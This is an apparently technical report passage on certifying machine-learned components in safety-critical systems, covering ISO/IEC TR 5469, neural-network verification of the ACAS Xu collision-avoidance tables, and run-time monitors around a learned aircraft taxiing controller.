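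The alarm summariser is harder to classify because its level depends on how operators use it. It is at Level A2 if operators rely on its summary when they carry out a safety function, and at Level C if they respond to the full alarm list and the summary only influences them. It is unlikely to qualify for Level D, because a summary that omits an alarm can draw operators' attention away from that alarm. Human supervision may not remove this risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice, does not understand why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes control.

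This result seems too strict for Level C, which includes AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If operators respond to the full alarm list, the summariser needs far less evidence than the model that shuts down the plant, but both get the same result under the scheme.

A conventional limiter on the feed rate could stop the optimiser from triggering the interlock too often, which might justify moving the optimiser to Level D. The limiter has to allow for how the plant responds. If the pressure can keep rising by 0.1 bar a second for three seconds after the feed closes, the limiter must act before the pressure reaches 2.3 bar to keep it below 2.6 bar. A fixed maximum feed rate might not be enough, because the safe rate depends on the current pressure. If the limits are too tight, the optimiser may only imitate the limiter, without benefiting the plant.

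### Analysing the training process

The failure modes of most trained networks, including language models, are hard to list. The methods section of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition addresses this problem with fault models. A fault model is a simplified description of what can go wrong, and it lets analysts examine each part of a system in the same way. In machine learning, those parts include the data sets, the model and the learning process.

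Process failure mode and effects analysis (PFMEA) applies the same idea to the steps of an activity. Manufacturers can use it on an assembly line. TR 5469 recommends using it on the training process to find sources of bias and other limitations before the component enters service. The report gives no worked example, but part of an analysis for a network that controls the valve might look like this:

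| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on the network | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect examples | No example has two failed transmitters | Nobody knows how it will respond to them | Compare the data with the hazard analysis, case by case |
| Label examples | Someone labels missing readings as low | It keeps the valve shut when two transmitters lose power | Have two people label each example independently |
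| Choose a version | Developers choose the one with the highest overall accuracy | It may never open the valve, because demands are rare | Count dangerous errors separately |

Analysts can make such a table reasonably complete because they know what the developers did at each step. But the table covers only failures in the development process. A network can still learn something unwanted from correctly labelled and well-chosen data, and TR 5469 states that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

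Random hardware faults are easier to study. Testers can change individual weights in the network, as a failing memory chip might, and count how many changes leave its behaviour safe. TR 5469 cites research in which deep neural networks were not very vulnerable to such errors.

### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the techniques in Part 3 one by one. It separates the general software that runs a model from the model itself, which is specific to the application. The table below gives a selection.

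| Technique | Software that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards, strongly typed languages | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Tracing safety requirements into software requirements | Applicable | Difficult in some cases |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for a whole application |
| Tests that execute every statement and branch | Applicable | Applicable to the code that describes the model, but less informative |
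| Limits on module size | Applicable | Count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines |
| Black-box testing, fault trees, analysis of the impact of changes | Applicable | Applicable |

The difficulty with requirements comes from tasks that, unlike following the valve rule, nobody can fully specify. If developers required a car to detect every pedestrian, for example, they would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

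A technique can apply to a neural network and still provide little evidence. Deep neural networks typically have no branching statements, so a single input may execute every line of the model's code. One test could then achieve 100% statement coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the model handles other inputs.

The annex is also meant for Class I components, which by definition already fit the existing standards, so it is most useful for the libraries and other ordinary code around a network. It shows developers of a Class II network which techniques they will have to replace, but not whether a particular replacement is good enough.

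### The successor that is to set requirements

ISO and IEC plan to follow TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. A technical specification can contain requirements, so an assessor could check a product against it. ISO and IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the third part closed on 10 April 2026, when ISO and IEC still listed it as a project.

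*Artificial intelligence*, the record of the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists three cases for which that part will set requirements: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps to design, develop or verify safety functions. Developers are to use the first part together with the existing functional safety standards. The guidance in the second part covers the same three cases, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. A related BSI proposal covers all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, and includes the effects of security threats on safety.

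These descriptions list subjects but give no acceptance limits. A useful specification would have to replace "appropriate set of requirements" with criteria an assessor could apply, such as how much testing a Class II network needs at each SIL. If it only made the existing lists of methods mandatory, developers would have more to document but could still disagree about when a network was safe enough.

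### Extending the old framework

Building on IEC 61508 has several advantages. A pressure vessel needs the same protection whether a program or a neural network controls the valve, so engineers can keep the hazard analysis and the target for the safety function. Existing methods cover much of an AI system, because much of it is conventional software and hardware. A separate standard for AI would make systems that combine a neural network with an ordinary interlock harder to assess, and that combination is often the safest way to use a neural network.

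The objection is that the most important part of the framework may not apply to neural networks. The figure that IEC 61508 accepts for software is based largely on experience with programs that people could read. There is no comparable experience with neural networks, so a Class II safety case must depend more on statistical testing, which Ladkin describes as controversial even for conventional safety software.

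ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes extending to AI the statistical assumptions used for hardware failures and "proven in use" software as "a relatively novel approach". It says that testing gives no hard upper limit on the error rate, and that any confidence interval depends on a realistic mix of test inputs. For the new edition of Part 7, IEC is revising the annex on "proven in use" with new wording and examples.

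TR 5469 suggests that testers include rare but dangerous events in proportion to their risk, which means more often than they occur in service. This is a good way to find faults, but the failure rate in the test no longer equals the failure rate in use. Suppose that a component fails on 2% of demands that occur with two dead transmitters and on no others. If half the test demands have two dead transmitters, the component fails on 1% of test demands. If one in 100 real demands does, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. If one in 10 does, the PFD is 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. Calculating the PFD therefore requires knowing how often two transmitters fail together in service.

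TR 5469's advice on redundancy has a weaker basis. It describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same inputs, and it recommends using different teams, data and hardware. These measures may help, but separately written programs still shared faults in the experiments by Knight and Leveson and by Ron and colleagues. TR 5469 also proposes using simulation to show that there are no common-cause failures. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies here too for very low failure rates.

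TR 5469 is also inconsistent about whether statistical evidence can help justify a Class III component. Its classification table offers no known route for Class III, but its section on statistical evaluation suggests using the results to help justify Class II and Class III components. An assessor could therefore cite the table to reject a language model that had passed thousands of tests, even though an engineer could cite the statistical section to support using it.

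## An aircraft collision-avoidance table replaced by a neural network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in millions of situations. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table using far less memory, and could then compare the networks with the table entry by entry. Developers usually can't check a neural network this way, because nobody has written a complete specification of what it should do.

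### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also gives advice about turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table for turns, which has seven inputs:

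- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

For each combination, the table contains scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees a second. Once a second, the system finds the entry nearest to its measurements and issues the advisory with the best score. This is a fixed procedure in which the previous advisory is a stored state, like the trip in the valve rule. To allow for sensor errors and several intruders at once, the full system combines scores from several entries, so it needs the scores as well as the winning advisory.

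Engineers calculated the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. The resulting table filled hundreds of gigabytes. They made it 180 times smaller by dropping entries where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million situations and 600 million scores, or a little over 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can store that easily, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes that would run on older equipment.

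A neural network with about 600,000 weights needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of separation and five previous advisories. Only one network runs in each situation, which is slightly faster than looking up the table, and all 45 together occupy less than 3 megabytes.

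### Where the networks and the table disagree

A network departs from the table when its highest-scoring advisory differs from the table's. Suppose the drone follows the advisory with the highest score, and the table gives −2.0 to a weak left turn and −2.3 to a strong one. If the network gives them −2.4 and −2.2, neither score is off by more than 0.4, but the drone turns twice as sharply as it should.

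Julian and colleagues reduced such reversals by increasing the training penalty when the network scored the table's best advisory too low or another advisory too high. With this change, the network preserved 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% before. Over the whole table, the single large network still gave a different advisory from the table's in 2.02% of situations, or about 2.4 million entries.

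Despite these differences, the large network led to fewer near-collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, at 1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55. The first set of small networks did worse than an updated table, at 1.85 against 1.47. After two changes to the training, their rate fell to 1.45. The difference from the updated table is then about 20 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, so it may be chance. Julian and colleagues think the networks sometimes did better because their scores change smoothly between the table's entries, whereas the table's scores jump from one entry to the next. In one simulated encounter, the networks turned the drone in the opposite direction from the table and avoided a near-collision.

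If the table is the specification, that turn was an error. An engineer who wants to accept the turn needs a different specification, such as a limit on the rate of near-collisions. Simulations can provide evidence that a network meets such a limit in encounters similar to the simulated ones, but they can't show that it matches the table exactly.

An average over all entries can also hide where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the table's output was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where it was a turn. The networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables, which could explain some of the disagreement. The five tables in this comparison have about 90 million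 entries each, while Julian and colleagues had 120 million in total. The pattern is still plausible, because the regions that need no turn are large and uniform, while the boundaries between turns are intricate.

### Searching for a counterexample

The networks also accept measurements that fall between the table's entries, so checking them against every entry still leaves most inputs untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a region.

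The method relies on the simple arithmetic in each network's 300 hidden nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. This operation, called a ReLU, makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that its output follows straight lines that change slope only where a node switches on or off.

A network with two hidden nodes can show how the search works. One node computes max(0, x − 1), the other computes max(0, 1 − x), and the output is their sum. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5 whenever x is between 2 and 3. The verifier searches for an x in that range with an output below 0.5. Throughout the range, the first node is on and the second is off, so the output is x − 1. This is always at least 1, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

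If the range is 0 to 3, either node could be on or off, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. When x is at least 1, the output is again x − 1, so x = 1.2 gives 0.2. This is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on 1.2.

Once each node is set to on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve them. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by starting from a trial solution that may break the on-or-off rule at some nodes and repairing those nodes one at a time. It splits on a node, checking the on and off cases separately, only after repairing that node five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node can take. After splits on about 10% of the nodes, this narrowing often determined whether each remaining node was on or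 off.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that they expected the collision-avoidance networks to have. In these networks, the lowest score is the best.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
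| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Advisories are consistent in other specific regions | 1 each | Proved | 5.5 to 50 hours |
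| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Two properties had counterexamples. For property 8, the network disagreed with the table on the counterexample, so the network was wrong, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. For property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant, so "clear of conflict" can score badly if the drone was already turning.

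Boniol and colleagues later checked the ten properties on the tables themselves and reported that several fail. This finding is weaker than it sounds because some of the checks differ from the original claims. The first two properties concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues checked a representation that contains only advisories, so they must have tested reworded versions. Property 5 failed on two of the five tables, but Katz and colleagues had claimed it for only one network, which handles a single previous advisory. The results still make it necessary to decide whether the table or the list of properties is the specification, because a network that imitates the table perfectly will violate every property the table violates.

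Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no simulation can do. But the ten properties don't cover most situations, and a network could satisfy them all and still turn a drone the wrong way in one of those. The properties also concern single advisories, not whole flights. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that aircraft controlled by the networks could never collide. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had proved some avoidance properties over whole encounters in 2019, but only for simplified versions of the system.

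### How rounding can undo a proof

The proofs apply to a network computed in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Reluplex also rounds, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth. They said that this increased their confidence in the proofs but did not guarantee that they were sound.

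*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that the problem can occur in practice, using image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard first adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter its classification. They then made tiny random changes to the image until rounding errors altered the classification, which the verifier had certified could not happen. Different software for running the same network rounds differently, so each version needed its own images.

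Even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can prove a property that the deployed network lacks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that current verifiers prove statements about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas a plant or an aircraft runs the network with rounded arithmetic. As with language models, the order of the additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their outputs accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

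An attacker would have to design such a network, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary rounding would change an advisory. In a network trained without tampering, rounding should matter only where two advisories have nearly equal scores. Engineers could guard against that by proving that the best advisory's score always beats the next best by more than the largest possible rounding error, if they can calculate that error for the aircraft's own computer. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known bounds.

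### Faster verification

Most leading verifiers now first calculate a range for each node's output and pass these ranges forward through the network. The ranges are wider than necessary because they ignore some of the connections between nodes. If the final range rules out a violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier divides the problem in two and tries again on each half. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses tighter ranges and reports proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for all the networks they apply to, including the four for which Reluplex failed to prove property 1.

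Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition includes 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks and allows 116 seconds for each. Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network on average to check property 1. Hardware accounts for part of the difference, since ten of the 13 tools in 2026 ran on graphics processors.

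The organisers also changed their rule on rounding. Previously, a counterexample could miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could return opposite results and both be correct. The input must now meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the fixed software also rounds, so its results in the closest cases may not hold on every computer.

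*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation for the ACAS Xu networks, instead of checking whether one exists. These bounds are closer to a probability of failure on demand, but as with statistical testing, they depend on having the right operational profile.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

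Since the whole table is available during development, engineers can find the network's errors before flight and store the correct advisories for those situations. Christensen and colleagues call this combination of network and stored advisories a Safety Net, and describe a 2021 design by Damour and colleagues that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the design kept the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system uses the table if a simple check finds that the current situation is in one of the stored boxes, and uses the network otherwise.

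The 2021 design differs from a run-time monitor, which judges outputs as they occur, because the developers decided in advance where to trust the network. Its guarantee also covered inputs between the table's entries, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source approximations of the collision-avoidance logic, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong.

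| System | Table entries | Entries the network gets right | Size of networks | Size of stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (turns) | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS (climbs and descents) | 36 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The system rounds its measurements to the nearest table entry before it consults the network or the stored corrections. The network therefore receives only inputs the developers have tested, and the combined system always gives the table's advisory for that entry. Testing every entry is the same kind of complete test used for the small valve network with 4.2 million inputs. The combined system would be just as correct with a badly trained network, but it would need more stored corrections.

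The rounding step removes the smoothness between table entries that Julian and colleagues thought had helped their networks avoid collisions. The test results also apply only if the network runs with the same arithmetic as in the test. Christensen and colleagues report timings from a workstation, so developers would need to repeat the full comparison on the aircraft's computer, in case its arithmetic rounds differently and reverses the order of two close scores.

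Size may be a bigger obstacle. HCAS allows only one speed for each aircraft and has 53,792 entries for each network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion entries for each network. If a network still got 0.35% of them wrong, it would need about 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, their figure for compact storage in HCAS, the corrections for 40 such networks would take over 2 gigabytes. That is as much memory as the original table the networks were meant to replace, although the networks would represent a far more detailed table.

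Boniol and colleagues compressed the table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the inputs. Many paths through the questions end in the same pattern, so the diagram stores each pattern once. A table of 944 megabytes shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and the five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes. They turned the diagrams into C code and compared its output with every entry in the tables. On a desktop computer, the code took 0.45 microseconds on average, against 1.58 for the neural networks.

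A neural network therefore seems unnecessary for a single intruder, as it was for the valve rule. But the diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory, and ACAS Xu needs the scores themselves to handle several intruders. Christensen and colleagues' networks have the same limitation, because they were trained only to identify that advisory. Both designs guarantee the right advisory for one intruder at one table entry, but neither reproduces the calculation that combines scores. The older networks do estimate the scores, but without a guarantee that the estimates are right.

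### What aviation regulators ask

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have issued initial guidance on certifying AI, according to Christensen and colleagues. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to bound how much worse a trained model might do on inputs outside its training data, to verify the model against requirements, and to show that it behaves stably across all the conditions it is designed for. EASA accepts that the usual mathematical bounds are too loose to be useful for large networks.

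Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets these objectives because it has no errors at any table entry, which leaves nothing to estimate. This seems right for a function that a table defines completely. The argument doesn't extend to a camera system that detects runways, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer. It is also the researchers' own reading of the objectives, based on simplified systems, and not a ruling by EASA.

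EASA opened consultation on its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The consultation was to last three months, and the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA wrote the specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that they form a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to the rules for particular parts of aviation through a second proposal in 2026.

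In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The draft adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, the highest of its four levels of AI. EASA defines Level 0 as AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

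The same collision-avoidance table and network could belong to different levels depending on how they are used. Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot judges each advisory before following it, which would fit Level 1. A drone that turned automatically, with nobody watching to reject a bad turn, would probably be at Level 3. EASA leaves fully autonomous AI to future work, if it is considered acceptable.

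Using a neural network would not relax the FAA's probability targets for large aeroplanes. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

SAE and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards in the United States and Europe, are also jointly writing a standard for developing learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming, under the number AS6983. Researchers have already drafted a safety argument for the 2021 hybrid design based on the standard's objectives.

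In their review, Christensen and colleagues don't name any learned component that a regulator has certified for use in flight. The closest cases they cite are demonstrations that machine learning can be compatible with existing development rules up to Level C, including one with a system that classifies runway signs. They consider standard verification methods insufficient for the more critical levels. EASA says it has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products that the existing rules don't fully cover. It does not name the products or say that any has been approved.

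## A learned aircraft taxiing system behind a run-time monitor

A network that steers from camera images has too many possible inputs for a table of correct answers like the one for collision avoidance. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes another approach, which the avionics company Collins Aerospace and its partners tried on a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. They left the network unverified and added monitors that could slow or stop the aircraft.

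### From a camera image to the nosewheel

Boeing's research network for this task, TaxiNet, takes images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates two quantities. The cross-track error is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A conventional controller converts them into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) uses the rule

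φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees further away from it, the controller steers back by 8.1 degrees. If the network wrongly estimates 1 metre and no heading error, the controller steers back by only 0.7 degrees, although it has followed its rule exactly.

Several versions of the network seem to exist, so a test result for one may not hold for another. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters, while *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes 24 layers.

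Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). In *SAVER*'s test of such a system without a monitor, the aircraft started 5 metres off the line and taxied 100 metres while random noise corrupted every image. The system could not achieve a 90% probability of holding the aircraft within 1 metre of the line. The noise was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often a real camera would cause such a failure.

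*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found a systematic and more specific failure. From one starting position, the network steered the aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft taxied successfully when the researchers covered a runway marking with a patch.

### From Simplex to an aviation practice

The design that Collins used dates from the 1990s. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

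Sorting a list shows how this works. A fast, untrusted program sorts the numbers, and a short verified program checks that they are in order and that none is missing. If the check fails, a slow verified program sorts the original list instead. The result is always correct, even when the fast program is wrong. But an aircraft that has run onto the grass cannot start over in this way, so its monitor has to act before the harm occurs.

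The standards body ASTM International adapted the design for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* places four verified parts around an unverified "complex function", such as a neural network:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values
- a safety monitor, which looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state
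- one or more recovery functions, which can keep it safe
- a switch, which passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function

The designer sets bounds within which the aircraft is safe, and a threshold inside them that triggers a recovery function when crossed. If the aircraft crosses the bounds, the whole arrangement has failed. ASTM also requires designers to identify the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it, and to use the system only in those conditions. For instance, if the brakes can't stop the aircraft on ice, it isn't acceptable to taxi there even with a perfect monitor.

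This moves the burden of proof to the four simpler parts. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the network's job calls for the highest level of development assurance, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet that level, but the network need not. Ideally, developers could later improve the network with little recertification. However, ASTM warns designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a poor complex function.

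The unverified component can be a person. The pilot is the complex function in ASTM's example of a ground-collision avoidance system, a version of which flies on American F-16s. The monitor predicts possible escape paths, compares them with a digital map of the terrain, and hands control to an autopilot when a crash is imminent. Acting too early will annoy pilots, but acting too late could leave too little room to recover if the monitor's data contain errors.

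### How early the switch must come

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at speed v towards a line that it must not cross. A time τ passes between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at a constant rate a. The monitor must switch while the distance to the line is still at least

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

At 25 knots (12.9 metres a second), with a one-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, d is 12.9 + 41.3, or about 54 metres. If the designer forgets the delay and sets the threshold at 41.3 metres, the aircraft will cross the line at about 7 metres a second. If the monitor triggers only when the aircraft reaches the line, the aircraft will stop about 54 metres past it.

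The unverified controller is still in command during the delay, so the designer must assume the worst it could do in that time. If it could accelerate the aircraft at 1 metre per second squared, the monitor would have to switch about 7 metres earlier. ASTM therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery.

The same calculation shows when to stop an aircraft that is drifting sideways. Assume the aircraft is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, the fallback brakes without steering, and the wheels stay on the runway as long as the aircraft is within 13 metres of the centreline. While braking, the aircraft drifts sideways by the stopping distance multiplied by sin 10° (0.174).

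| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance, including delay | Sideways drift | Furthest from the line at which the monitor can still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 knots | 2 m/s² | 54 m | 9.4 m | 3.6 m |
| 25 knots | 1 m/s² (wet) | 96 m | 16.6 m | Too late even on the line |
| 5 m/s (about 10 knots) | 2 m/s² | 11 m | 2.0 m | 11.0 m |
| 5 m/s (about 10 knots) | 1 m/s² (wet) | 17.5 m | 3.0 m | 10.0 m |

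If the monitor's position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres, the 3.6 metres in the first row shrinks to 1.6. Boeing allowed the aircraft to stray 1.5 metres in normal operation, so there would be almost no gap between acceptable steering and an emergency stop. The second row is close to a case in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), where the aircraft taxis in low visibility at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. In those conditions, the aircraft would have to go slower, or the monitor would have to act on a much smaller heading error.

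### The monitors and the tests

The taxiing system that Cofer describes issues three commands. NORMAL leaves the network's steering in effect. SLOW reduces the speed, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. HALT stops the aircraft. The choice depends on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked.

Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network, and a selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence.

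- The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements over time. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres a second would put it 3 metres out after a minute.
- A conventional vision program finds the centreline from edges and patterns in an image. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and its estimate can reset the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor uses acceleration measurements if the other two are unavailable. It starts from the best estimate that GPS or vision has supplied, but a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put it 18 metres out after a minute.

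A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. Its result helps the system decide when to let the network resume after a SLOW or HALT command.

The engineers generated the selector and the command logic from formal specifications, with a proof that each matches its specification. The proof covers the choice between estimates but can't establish that the chosen estimate is right. If all three monitors put the aircraft on the centreline when it is 8 metres away, the verified logic will issue NORMAL, as its specification requires.

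To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained a network poorly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. Without the monitors, the network produced the unsafe behaviour they wanted to simulate. With the monitors on, the system intervened and, according to Cofer, maintained safety. In another run, at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images, the monitors intervened because of the predicted cross-track error.

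The slides show individual runs and don't report how often the system succeeded, missed a failure or stopped unnecessarily, so they don't provide enough data to estimate its reliability. They do show that the mechanism can handle a network that fails because the light has changed. Collins Aerospace calls the fault in its demonstration a "simulated defect", and a well-trained network's rare failures might look quite different.

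### One in a million hours, on one condition

Suppose the network gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe output in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected unsafe output in a million hours. This is correct if the monitor's miss rate applies to the unsafe outputs the network produces in service. But to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those outputs, testers would need about 3,000 such outputs without a miss, which would take three million hours to collect.

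Testers will therefore usually measure the monitor on faults they create. Multiplying the two rates then assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network fails than at other times. This assumption is doubtful if the monitor and the network share a camera, because glare or a dirty lens could make both fail. Writing their programs separately would not remove this problem, because separately written programs have failed together even with correct inputs.

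Let s be the share of the network's unsafe outputs that come from a camera problem that also defeats the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate of undetected unsafe outputs per hour is

0.001 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.001)

The last column of the table below uses the standard reliability function, e^(−λt), which gives the chance of no failure in t hours when the failure rate is λ. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's, also presents this function. The example is a hypothetical fleet that taxis for 50,000 hours a year.

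| Share of failures with a common camera cause | Undetected unsafe outputs | Chance that the fleet has none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 hours | 90% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 hours | 58% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 hours | 0.6% |

If even one failure in 100 has a common cause, the rate is 11 times higher. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would barely improve the rate, to one in about 99,000 hours.

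The GPS monitor avoids most of this problem because it doesn't depend on an image, much as Sizewell B's second protection system avoided the faults of the first system's software. The protection is weaker when the vision monitor takes over. Cofer's diagram shows a single camera, and if the vision monitor shares it with the learned system, the last row of the table might apply while GPS is unavailable. If GPS were unavailable 1% of the time, the overall rate would then double to about one in 500,000 hours. The resets could also spread an error from one monitor to another. If the vision program misidentified another painted line as the centreline, it could reset the GPS position to the wrong place, and the inertial monitor might later start from there.

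The product also leaves out failures of the fallback. If the brakes fail to hold the aircraft on the runway one time in 1,000, that adds another failure in a million hours, even with no common cause. If the monitor stops the aircraft unnecessarily once in 100 hours, ten of every 11 stops will be false alarms, and an aircraft standing on an active runway is a hazard. Cofer therefore lists fewer unnecessary stops as a safety requirement, alongside staying on the runway.

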